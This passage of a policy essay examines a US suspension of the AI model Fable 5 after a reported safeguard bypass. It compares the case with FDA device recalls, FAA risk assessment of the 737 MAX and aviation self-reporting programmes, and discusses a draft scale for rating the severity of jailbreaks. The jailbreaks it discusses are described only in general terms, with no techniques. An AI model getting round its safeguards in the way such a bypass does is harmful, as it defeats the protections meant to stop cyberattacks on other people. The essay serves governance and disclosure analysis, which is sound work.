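The best argument for the order is that officials could reverse a suspension but not an attack. They had a report that a safeguard had failed on a model whose developer had spent months warning about its powers, and they could not know within hours how far the failure went. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out this view, in which the government stops the export first and settles the technical merits later.

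That view also answers part of Anthropic's defence. An administration official told Axios that other models did not threaten national security in the same way because they had not passed the level Mythos set. On this reasoning, GPT-5.5's ability to find the same minor flaws did not matter, because anyone who bypassed its safeguards would reach a less capable model. Amodei had himself argued earlier in June that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors judged unacceptably risky. He had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, which the letter did not provide.

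Anthropic mainly objected that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Many of them had an interest in the outcome because they would have lost a useful tool, but they also knew better than most people what attackers could already do without Fable.

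The order was broader than the reported problem. It cut off vetted partners who were using Mythos 5 to repair software, and it threatened to block foreign researchers at Anthropic from the model they might have needed to fix. Britain asked for an exemption for its nationals and companies, and the administration refused. Critics pointed out that the order would also cut off UK AISI, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

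Senator Mark Warner cited the administration's hostility to Anthropic and asked whether the order was based on objective security concerns, CyberScoop reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to critics' suspicions by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with the company. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. Amazon did report a bypass, and the evidence doesn't show that officials invented the security concern. But a regulator with published criteria could have rebutted suspicions about its motive much more easily.

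A pause of a few days for Fable was defensible given what officials knew that Friday, but the longer shutdown is harder to defend. Anthropic's engineers were in Washington within two days, and Commerce never publicly explained why Americans had to go without Fable for another two weeks, or why the vetted users of Mythos had to wait until 26 June. Part of the problem was that no federal statute let officials suspend a public AI model while they checked its safeguards. So when Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable, officials used a law about foreigners, which did not let them treat a suspicious user differently from an American hospital.

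The order may also affect what companies tell the government. Nolan reported a warning from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that it could discourage AI developers from being open with officials. Kessler suggested the opposite in July. Asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order. Anthropic promised to share more after the suspension, but officials already had Amazon's report by then, so Anthropic's response is little evidence of what a company would do with a bad result that nobody else had found.

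## How regulators decide on a recall or a grounding

Officials had no agreed scale for judging how serious Amazon's finding about Fable 5 was. The FDA and the FAA routinely face similar questions, and both have written methods for deciding what to do about a product after a fault is reported. These methods don't guarantee a good decision, but when the FAA misjudged the Boeing 737 MAX, investigators could read its written risk estimate and see what officials had known.

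### A device recall begins with the company

A medical device recall can be a removal, which takes the device away from where people use it, or a correction, which fixes it on the spot. Corrections can include repairs, software updates, new labels and extra monitoring of patients, so a recalled pacemaker may stay in the patient's chest. In these terms, switching Fable 5 off was close to a removal, and adding a new classifier was a correction.

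A manufacturer that corrects or removes a medical device to reduce a risk to health must report this to the FDA within 10 working days of starting. *§ 806.10 Reports of corrections and removals*, published in the eCFR, requires the company to describe what happened, list any injuries, give the number of devices affected and name everyone who received them. The company can file the report and still deny that its device hurt anyone. If it decides that a correction does not need reporting, it must write down why, have a designated person review the reasoning, and show FDA staff the record on request.

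The duty does not cover what the FDA calls a stock recovery, in which the company fixes or pulls back devices that have not left its control. A maker therefore does not have to file one of these reports about a fault it finds and repairs before sale, though the FDA may learn of the fault when it reviews a high-risk device for approval. A similar duty for AI developers would not cover most of what they volunteer about unreleased models, and they have no approval process through which a regulator might learn of it.

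### How the FDA rates the danger

The FDA then makes its own assessment, called a health hazard evaluation. Staff consider whether anyone has been hurt, who is most at risk, how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. The 2021 edition of the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* includes the worksheet they use. The choices for severity range from "life-threatening" to no health consequences, and those for probability are every time, reasonable probability, remote, unlikely and unknown. Evaluators do not have to produce a number, but under the guidance they should relate the known injuries to the product's total exposure, such as the number of devices implanted. Ten injuries among 200 patients indicate a much higher risk than ten among 2 million, which is one reason the company has to report how many devices it distributed.

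A separate part of the worksheet covers whether removing the product would seriously disrupt treatment. Under the instructions, this assessment should not affect the hazard rating. Separating the two questions would have helped in the Fable dispute. Security experts complained that defenders had lost a valuable tool, which was a good argument about what the government should do but was irrelevant to how dangerous Amazon's bypass was.

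The evaluation places each recall in one of three classes. The counts and examples below come from GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), which analysed 3,934 recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

| Class | Danger from using the device | Example | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of death or serious harm | Blood pump catheters that pierced the wall of the heart | 350 |
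| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Joint replacement parts packed in defective bags, which could make them wear out sooner | 3,468 |
| III | Harm unlikely | A breathing circuit with the wrong expiry date on its packaging | 116 |

A company has usually started its recall by the time the FDA assigns the class, so the class does not decide whether the recall happens. In 2024 the FDA took an average of 32 business days to classify the most serious recalls, down from 45 in 2020. That is slow for a public warning, so in November 2024 the agency began piloting early alerts for some types of device. In one case it alerted the public three business days after the company began its recall.

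### Voluntary recalls and the order behind them

The company writes the recall plan, which covers how far down the supply chain the recall will go, whether the company will warn the public, and how many customers, from none to all, it will contact to check that they received the recall notice and acted on it. The FDA reviews the plan and suggests changes, but GAO found that the agency cannot make the company adopt them in a recall that the company began itself. In one case, the manufacturer wanted to change a device's instructions and the FDA wanted the device removed. The manufacturer agreed to remove it after emails and several teleconferences.

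Persuasion can take much longer. In 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers about a silicone breathing tube that could block a patient's airway. The manufacturer sent out a safety notice with new advice two days later, and in September the FDA classified the recall as Class I, the most serious category. The manufacturer did not tell customers to stop using the tube until July 2024, nearly two years later. By then it had received 77 complaints dating back to 2020, some involving brain injury or death.

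If a company does nothing, the FDA can formally request a recall. It reserves these requests for urgent cases and usually has enough evidence by then to take the company to court. A senior official has to approve the request, and staff prepare one public statement in case the company agrees and another in case it refuses. GAO found one requested recall in its five years of data.

The FDA's last resort is a mandatory order under Part 810 of its regulations. According to the agency's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, it first gives the company a chance to consult. If it then finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause death or serious harm, it can order the company to stop distributing the device at once and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The company can then ask for a hearing or a written review. The hearing can consider whether the FDA should turn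 the order into a recall, according to the text of the rule on FindLaw. If the FDA decides on a recall, it has 15 working days to amend the order (LegalFix, *§ 810.13*).

The Part 810 sequence would suit a dangerous AI model better than the export control letter did. Both take effect immediately, which matters if the danger is real, but under Part 810 the agency must first make a finding that the company can dispute, and the company has the right to request a hearing soon after the order takes effect.

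The required finding is demanding, though. Part 810 defines "reasonable probability" as "more likely than not", according to the text on CustomsMobile. The definition alone doesn't specify whether the probability applies to each patient or to everyone with the device as a group. If a defect kills one patient in 1,000, any given patient will almost certainly survive it, but among 10,000 patients at least one death is almost certain. A law on AI models would have to be clearer, because nearly every individual use of a model is harmless and the danger comes from the combined risk of all uses.

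Congress gave the FDA its mandatory recall power in 1990. The agency has used it four times, on a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution, and has not used it since 1992. In GAO's five years of data, companies identified the problem in 3,788 of the 3,934 recalls, or 96%.

One explanation is that companies act early because they know an order could follow. FDA officials gave GAO another, that ordering a recall takes a great deal of time and staff. Both are probably true. The 96% figure also counts only recalls that took place, so it leaves out any danger that the company did not report and the FDA missed. In 2023, FDA inspectors found that one manufacturer had not reported burns caused by its warming blanket for hypothermia patients and had no proper procedure for reporting such injuries. It began a recall in December 2024, nine months after the FDA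 sent a warning letter.

The FDA also lacks the staff to follow recalls through to the end. It aims to close a recall within three months of the company finishing its work, but 74% of the recalls GAO could measure took longer. A trade association told GAO that patients may choose a less suitable treatment because a device the company has already fixed still appears to be under recall. Any AI regulator that can impose restrictions on a model will also need staff to lift them.

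### How the FAA estimates risk

The FAA relies more on calculation. Aircraft manufacturers must report certain failures and defects to the agency, and its engineers look for those that could recur across a fleet. The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive only if it finds that a product has an unsafe condition and that the condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. It normally publishes a proposal and invites comments first. In an emergency, it sends the directive straight to aircraft owners and operators, who must comply by the deadline or stop flying the aircraft.

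For large passenger aircraft, the engineers estimate the danger with the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which the FAA set out in a handbook in 2011. If a failure occurs at a steady rate, the basic calculation is:

expected deaths = flight hours × failures per flight hour × chance that a failure causes an accident × deaths per accident

Exposure is measured in flight hours, which depend on how many aircraft have the fault, how much each one flies and how long the fault remains.

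In a hypothetical fleet of 400 aircraft with a faulty valve, each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year and has 20 years of service left, for a total of 24 million flight hours. If the valve fails once in every million hours, the expected number of failures is 24. If one failure in 50 leads to a crash, the expected number of crashes is 0.48, and at 100 deaths per crash, the expected number of deaths is 48.

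The FAA can use the same calculation to decide how long airlines may take to make the repair. If airlines replace the valves at a steady pace over one year, the fleet flies about 600,000 hours with the fault instead of 24 million, and the expected number of deaths falls from 48 to 1.2. Engineers also calculate the risk to each person on board per hour of flight, because a fault on only a few aircraft can be very dangerous to the people on them even when the expected total is low. They compare the results with guideline levels, and a review board then decides what to do.

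The results are only as reliable as the least certain of these numbers. Engineers can count aircraft and flight hours fairly accurately, and maintenance records help them estimate the failure rate. The chance that a failure causes an accident is much harder to estimate because it often depends on how a startled crew reacts. If pilots in the example lost the aircraft after one failure in 5 instead of one in 50, every result would be ten times higher.

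### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down when it calculated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and most pilots did not know the software existed.

The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive on 7 November. It gave airlines three days to add instructions to the flight manual for stopping the stabiliser, the movable surface on the tail, from forcing the nose down. The directive did not name MCAS or require any change to it. Boeing began rewriting the software, which would take months.

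In early December, FAA engineers completed a TARAM analysis. They estimated that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's life of several decades. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, and the estimate did not become public until a congressional hearing a year later.

The estimate of 15 accidents assumed that nobody would ever repair the fleet, but the FAA expected Boeing to repair it. The agency believed the directive would keep the risk acceptable in the meantime, because pilots now had instructions for handling the problem. A rough calculation shows how officials could have believed this. Fifteen accidents over 30 to 45 years is one every two or three years. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were flying at the time, out of several thousand that Boeing expected to build. If the fleet was a tenth of its eventual size, the estimate implied one accident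 every 20 to 30 years, or roughly a 2% chance of one during a six-month wait.

But the same calculation should have made officials doubt the estimate. The MAX had been in service for only 17 months, with an even smaller fleet, when the Lion Air aircraft crashed, so an accident expected once in decades had happened almost immediately. The day before, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew, who recovered with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. MCAS was therefore known to have misfired on two flights, one of which ended in a crash. That is far too few flights to establish a rate, but it gave officials little reason to be confident in how pilots would react.

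On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after take-off, killing 157 people. The crew had cut the electric power to the stabiliser, as the instructions required, but could not move it by hand at the speed they were flying. They then restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

China, the European Union and many other authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within two days of its second fatal crash, on 10 March 2019. On 12 March the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that the agency's review had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. The FAA grounded it by emergency order the next day, citing evidence from the crash site and new satellite data that showed similarities between the two flights that had crashed. It kept the MAX grounded in the United States until November 2020, when it approved new software and required it through an airworthiness directive.

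The House transportation committee's investigation concluded in September 2020 that the FAA and Boeing had gambled with public safety after the first crash. Its chairman, Peter DeFazio, had already accused the FAA of taking that risk despite its own calculations. The FAA responded that it acts on data and had none linking the two accidents before 13 March. The FAA had also approved the aircraft without a full account of MCAS from Boeing, and the Justice Department later prosecuted Boeing for failing to provide one.

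The committee had the better argument about the months after Lion Air. The FAA did not need a link between two crashes to act on the first, since its own engineers had already found that the design was unsafe. Its interim measure also depended on the chance that a crew would fail to cope, which was the number it knew least about. Grounding the fleet would have removed the risk whatever that chance was. The cost would have been high, but the FAA could have estimated it and lifted the grounding once Boeing had finished the software.

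By contrast, the officials who suspended Fable 5 stopped all use of it on much weaker evidence of danger than the FAA had. There had been no comparable accident, and no one has published a written estimate of the risk. The case for stopping a product depends on how likely the harm is, so acting faster than the FAA did in 2018 does not make the suspension right.

### The proposed scale for jailbreaks

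On 30 June Anthropic outlined the scale that it and its partners were drafting in response to the Fable dispute. It rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many different kinds of attack the same technique makes possible.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
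- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

After Fable was back online, Anthropic published a fuller version, which it still called an early draft. It scores a jailbreak on each of the four criteria and adds the scores to give a level on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Reviewers can raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block it.

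Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a common piece of logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbroken model that found it that month, before any other tool could, would have given attackers something new. The same finding today gives them nothing and scores zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

Amazon's bypass would probably also score at or near zero because, according to Anthropic's evidence, weaker models could find the same flaws. But the score reflects only what testers have tried, so it would not have reassured an official worried about what else the bypass might unlock.

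Measuring a jailbreak's severity against existing tools makes the same jailbreak rate lower as rival models improve, even if the models together have made attacks more common. The comparison shows how much one developer adds to the danger, which is a fair basis for deciding whether to single out that developer, but a government also needs to know the total danger.

The scale resembles TARAM in several ways. Both break a danger into parts, including how easily a fault turns into harm and how bad that harm would be. Adding scores may not differ much from the FAA's multiplication. If each extra point stood for a fixed multiple, such as five times the danger, adding points would be equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. But Anthropic doesn't tie the points to measured quantities, so a total of 12 doesn't correspond to any number of expected attacks. In this respect the scale is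 closer to the FDA's worksheet, which also relies on informed judgement and broad categories.

The most obvious gap in the four criteria is that none of them measures how many people can reach the model. A jailbreak that worked equally well on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be a much bigger problem on Fable, which was open to everyone. The discoverability criterion covers part of this, since a technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero and one that is already public gets full marks. An official who leaks a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity, which is another reason for agencies to limit who sees a confidential report.

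AI developers could supply some of the missing figures more easily than device makers can. A company that runs a model on its own servers can count its users, the requests its classifiers block and the known uses of a jailbreak. It can't count the users who intend harm, and it has no accident record for estimating how often a dangerous answer leads to an attack. Past failure rates are also a weaker guide than in aviation, because attackers will use a jailbreak more once they learn that it works, whereas publicity about a faulty valve doesn't make it fail more often.

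The draft also sets no level at which a government should restrict a model. Anthropic has said that in the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple power grids or banks, it would begin putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It has not said at what level it would take a model offline. The FDA's classes do not trigger a recall either, but the agency has a separate legal test for ordering one, and the FAA has its guideline levels. Officials using the CJS scale would have to set their own threshold, possibly within an afternoon.

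Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposed jailbreak scale with three systems that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it soon, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. The jailbreak scale combines parts of CVSS and EPSS but has no equivalent of SSVC. Software companies needed all three because a severe flaw that nobody is exploiting may be less urgent than a moderate one that criminals are using every day.

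The draft also does not give the scoring to anyone independent. Researchers can submit jailbreaks through a public programme, but Anthropic reviews them. The rule against lowering a final level does not stop a developer from getting a low result by choosing low values for the four scores at the start. The FDA deals with this by classifying recalls itself, even when the company has found the fault and designed the remedy. The FAA's engineers also made their own estimate for the MAX, though they depended on Boeing for much of what they knew about the aircraft.

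CAISI is the obvious candidate to score jailbreaks in the United States, because it already tests both models and safeguards. It would need access to the jailbreak itself and to weaker models for comparison, and it would have to publish at least the level it assigned. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so a developer whose safeguards failed on questions about biological weapons would need a different one. The comparison with existing tools would also be harder, because testers cannot safely try out a pathogen the way they can run a software exploit on an isolated computer.

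## Promises not to punish those who report

A severity scale for jailbreaks helps officials only if someone tells them about the jailbreak. The FAA has spent about 50 years trying to get people in aviation to report their own mistakes, mainly by protecting those who do from penalties. It offers this protection through three programmes, two mainly for individuals and one for companies.

### When it pays to report

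Suppose a company finds a fault that nobody else knows about. Let D be the expected cost of disclosing it to the government, including any fine, lost sales and bad publicity. If the company stays silent, the finding comes out anyway with probability q, and the company then pays a larger cost, L. A company that cares only about its costs will disclose when:

D < q × L

If D is $20 million and L is $50 million, silence costs the company an average of $15 million when q is 0.3. That is less than D, so the company says nothing. When q is 0.5, silence costs an average of $25 million, so the company discloses. The company discloses once q rises above D ÷ L, which is 0.4 in this example.

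A government can lower D by promising leniency. It can also raise q through inspections and whistleblower protections, or raise L by punishing concealment more heavily. Business partners affect q too, as Amazon did when it reported the Fable 5 bypass to officials.

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed a similar choice in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In their model, lawbreakers who confess pay a fine set just below what they would pay on average if they stayed silent. If the full fine is 50 and the chance of getting caught is 0.3, the fine for confessing would be just under 15. Lawbreakers still pay about as much on average, so the offer hardly weakens deterrence. The state saves the expense of tracking down people who confess, and people who dislike risk prefer a small certain fine to the chance of a large one.

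In this model, confessing reduces the fine but doesn't eliminate it. If the state waived the whole fine, people could break the law on purpose, confess and lose nothing. The FAA usually waives the whole penalty, so it has to address this problem in other ways, mainly by excluding deliberate violations and requiring a repair.

A promise not to fine a company removes only part of D. If fines account for 8 of D's 20, waiving them cuts D to 12, and the company discloses even when q is 0.3. If fines account for only 3, D falls to 17 and the company stays silent at the same q.

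The inequality also assumes that the company has already found the fault, but a company can choose not to look. Suppose it would pay only 30 if a fault it never knew about became public, because nobody could accuse it of hiding the fault. If q is 0.5, not knowing about an existing fault costs 15 on average, while finding and disclosing it costs 20. This company would report any fault it found, but it does better by not testing. To make testing worthwhile, the government would have to reduce D from 20 to below 15.

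The inequality also leaves out the benefit to everyone else. A company that reports a fault can fix it before it hurts anyone, but a company that hides one may leave it in place to avoid drawing attention. Robert Innes added this benefit to the theory in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (1999). It can justify more leniency than Kaplow and Shavell's model does, provided the company makes the repair.

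### Reports that go to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

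The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had an obvious reason not to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. It therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research and punishes nobody, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Anyone can use it, and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how it works:

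1. The reporter sends NASA a form. One strip of the form carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA screens the report. It refers crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached.
3. In all other cases, NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the reporter. It keeps no copy.
4. NASA removes anything else that could identify the people involved. It then sends urgent warnings to the FAA and others who can act on them.

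The returned strip proves that the reporter filed. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports, but it may hear of the same event from someone else, such as an air traffic controller. It can then investigate and record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot produces the strip and meets the programme's other conditions. One of these is that the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years.

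NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and AIN (2025), an aviation news service, gives a monthly average of 11,000 for 2025. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. In total it has received over 2.3 million reports and issued about 8,150 safety alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. Most reports describe something too small to need an alert, but researchers can search many of them for patterns in a public database.

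### A committee that decides on the remedy

NASA cannot make anyone retrain a pilot or rewrite a checklist. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) handles such corrections. It covers employees of airlines, repair stations and other companies that have signed an agreement with the FAA and, usually, a union.

An employee reports to the company's ASAP manager, who passes the report to a review committee. The committee has one member from management, one from the union or employee group, and one FAA inspector. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the members have to reach a consensus on whether to accept the report and what to do about it, which means each must find the decision acceptable, even if they don't all think it is the best one. If they cannot agree about a possible violation, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept the report.

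Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee. The employee may have to complete training or counselling, and loses the protection if they don't. The company, by contrast, can decline to change its procedures when the committee recommends it, although the manager must record the reason.

How the FAA can use a rejected report depends on why the committee rejected it. If the report involves a crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification, the FAA can use all of it as evidence. If the committee rejects a report for another reason, such as recklessness, the FAA may use only basic facts like the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, and has to gather its own evidence. This limit makes filing less risky for an employee who is unsure whether a report qualifies.

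Employees don't always understand these limits. AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program* describes a government audit that found that the rules on exclusions were unclear and that some employees mistook the programme for an amnesty. American and Delta had earlier left the programme temporarily because of concerns that pilots faced punishment despite their disclosures. Any party to an agreement can leave at any time, so each side has to keep the others' trust.

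### Airlines that report themselves

Of the three programs, the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP) is the most similar to disclosure by an AI developer, because the company reports its own conduct. An airline that discovers it has broken an FAA rule can avoid a civil penalty by reporting the violation and fixing it.

Under the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), an airline must notify the agency within 24 hours of detecting a violation, and normally before the FAA learns of it some other way. The airline must already have stopped the violation. The FAA inspector responsible for the airline decides whether to accept the disclosure, and a senior manager reviews the decision. The airline then has 10 business days to send a written report with a plan to prevent a recurrence, or 30 calendar days if the plan takes longer to develop. The FAA reviews the plan and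 monitors the work. Finally, the airline audits its own fix, and both FAA officials must agree before the case closes.

A company risks more under this programme than an employee does under ASAP. If the FAA rejects a disclosure, it can use the entire report as evidence against the airline, unless it found no violation. The airline has to include this risk in D. For example, if disclosure costs 10 when the FAA accepts it and 60 when the FAA rejects it, and the airline expects a rejection one time in five, then D is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20.

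The FAA's promise is also only a policy, and the document that sets it out states that it does not have the force of law. But courts may still hold the agency to it. AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* (2009) describes a case in which a federal appeals court in Washington sided with an individual who claimed the policy's protection.

| | ASRS | ASAP | VDRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone, mostly pilots | Employees of participating companies | Airlines, repair stations and other certified companies |
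| Who receives the report | NASA | The company, then the committee | The FAA |
| Deadline | 10 days after the violation, or after the person knew or should have known of it | The committee decides, and lateness does not count if the report is the only source | 24 hours after detection |
| Protection | No fine or suspension, though the FAA can record a violation | No FAA action, and no company discipline based on the report | No civil penalty |
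| Main exclusions | Deliberate acts, crimes, accidents, lack of competence | Deliberate or reckless acts, crimes, drugs, alcohol, falsification | Deliberate or reckless acts, doubts about whether the company is fit to operate |
| Repeat violations | No waiver if the FAA found a violation in the past five years | The committee can exclude them | The FAA decides case by case |
| Volume | More than 10,000 reports a month | 2,079 reports in 2025 in one charter operators' scheme | 98% of larger airlines took part between 2008 and 2014 |

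The report volumes are not comparable, and only the ASRS figure is a current national count. The FAA keeps combined ASAP data on an internal site that the public cannot see. The 2,079 reports, covering 1,458 events, come from the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*.

### Southwest Airlines

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. An airworthiness directive required the inspections because repeated pressurisation can weaken an aircraft's skin until it tears open. Southwest had flown the planes nearly 60,000 times since the previous June. It disclosed the violation to the FAA on 15 March.

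The rules in force at the time promised an airline a letter of correction instead of a civil penalty, as an earlier FAA circular on the programme shows, but required it to stop the violation at once. Southwest kept flying the aircraft for another eight days, on about 1,450 more flights, before it had inspected them all. The FAA's supervising maintenance inspector for the airline knowingly allowed this. When Southwest inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in several.

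Two other FAA inspectors, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, objected. Boutris had been raising concerns about Southwest's compliance for years. The two inspectors got little response from their managers and eventually took the case to Congress. The inspectors' union, PASS, told the Senate it was "an unfortunate indication of the overall culture" that FAA staff had to look for help outside the agency.

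The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine on 6 March 2008, almost a year after the disclosure and four weeks before the House transportation committee held a hearing on the case. Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. The FAA said the size of the proposed fine reflected the flights Southwest made after learning about the missed inspections.

The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, who audits the FAA, testified at the hearing and published a review in June 2008. In *Further Actions Are Needed to Improve FAA's Oversight* (2014), his office summarised the problem as the FAA letting a major airline repeatedly disclose violations of mandatory safety directives without making sure that it had fixed the cause. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *FAA inspectors cozy up to airlines* (2008), the inspector general's office had told Congress that such joint programmes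 depended on "the integrity of the people using them".

Southwest did disclose, so the incentive to report worked. The failure came afterwards, when an inspector treated the disclosure as if it had dealt with the danger. A promise not to fine an airline for missing an inspection doesn't settle whether the uninspected aircraft may fly. The inspector also had a reason to be lenient, since he worked with the airline every day and a run of tidy disclosures made his oversight look good.

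### What changed afterwards

The transportation secretary appointed five outside experts to review the FAA's approach to safety. Their 120-day review produced 13 recommendations, some about voluntary disclosure, as team members recounted in AeroSafety World (2008). The team wanted a more senior official to approve disclosures, and the FAA made senior managers sign off on accepting and closing each case. A later FAA rule barred airlines for two years from using former inspectors who had recently overseen them as their representatives to the agency. In 2012 Congress required the FAA to check that an airline had not already disclosed a violation with the same root cause.

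The inspector general's office published another review of the programme in 2014. It visited 10 airlines and the FAA offices that oversaw them, and examined 110 disclosures. For 77 of these, FAA inspectors had recorded no details of how they followed up on the repair. Seven of the 10 offices did not routinely read the airlines' audits of their own fixes, and three of the airlines had not done the audits.

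Checking for repeats was also harder than Congress had assumed, because the reporting system had no field for the root cause. Inspectors at eight offices said they usually relied on memory, although many offices had high staff turnover. One new inspector accepted three disclosures from an airline about flying with too few flight attendants before realising the FAA had already accepted nine similar ones.

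The FAA has since added the missing field. In its 2024 rules, it asks airlines to name up to five root causes and tells inspectors to review them. Adding a second signature in 2008 had not solved the problem by itself, because 42 of the 110 reports lacked enough information for a senior manager to judge whether the fix worked. A government that copied the programme for AI would need staff who could test whether a developer had repaired a safeguard.

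### Evidence that protection brings in reports

Danish air traffic controllers used to rarely report their mistakes because they could be prosecuted and journalists could obtain the reports. A law passed in 2001 protected controllers from punishment if they reported within 72 hours, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage or substance abuse. In the first year, the country's air traffic control provider received 980 reports, up from 15 the year before. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, who worked for the provider, gives these numbers in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*.

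The danger in Danish skies can't have risen 65-fold in a year, so controllers must have been leaving many incidents unreported. The law removed the threat of punishment, but it also made reporting compulsory, so a controller could get in trouble for staying silent, and it made breaching a reporter's confidentiality an offence. Denmark therefore lowered D and raised L in the inequality at the same time, and we can't separate the two effects using these figures. Some of the rise probably also came from minor events that controllers would not have thought worth reporting before.

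Changes in the number of reports are also hard to interpret on their own. When reports from American charter operators fell in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation suggested to AIN that safety might have improved or that employees might be taking part less. In 2015, the FAA began using training and counselling for many violations that it would once have punished, but GAO found in 2020 that the agency had not evaluated whether this made flying safer.

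Economists have better data on companies, thanks to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under an audit policy that took effect in 1996, the EPA waives the part of a fine that reflects how serious a violation was if a company finds the violation through its own checks, reports it promptly (now within 21 days) and corrects it. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule, so a company should not profit by breaking it and reporting the violation later. This policy is closer to Kaplow and Shavell's reduced fine than the FAA's full waiver is.

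In *Coerced Confessions*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to use the policy if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. Facilities were also more likely to use it in places that gave them legal immunity for what they disclosed. Both results fit the inequality, since enforcement raises q and immunity lowers D. In *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, Sarah Stafford (2007) also found that frequently inspected facilities disclosed more. Facilities that disclosed were then less likely to be inspected in later years, and she warned that some might disclose strategically for this benefit.

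Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that the violations companies disclosed were typically minor compared with those the EPA found itself, and were often failures to keep or submit records. A company can use such a programme to build goodwill without disclosing its worst problems. But Toffel and Short found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. The two findings are compatible, because a company may take its own checks more seriously after it has begun to report small faults.

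There is fairly good evidence that protection brings in more reports, but only weak evidence that it brings in the most serious ones. The EPA studies also suggest that leniency works best on companies that expect an inspection. The US government has no inspectors with a right to enter an AI company and examine its unreleased models, so q depends largely on employees, customers and rivals.

Technical monitoring might eventually raise q, but it does not yet do so. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models while people use them. Fifteen already had some commercial technology behind them, but that assessment assumed the company running the model would cooperate, which a company hiding a bad test result might not do.

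### Proposals for AI

Several prominent proposals for safe harbours in AI protect people other than the developer. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for outside evaluators and whistleblowers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. These measures would raise q by making it easier for others to find and report faults, but they would not reduce what a developer loses by reporting its own faults.

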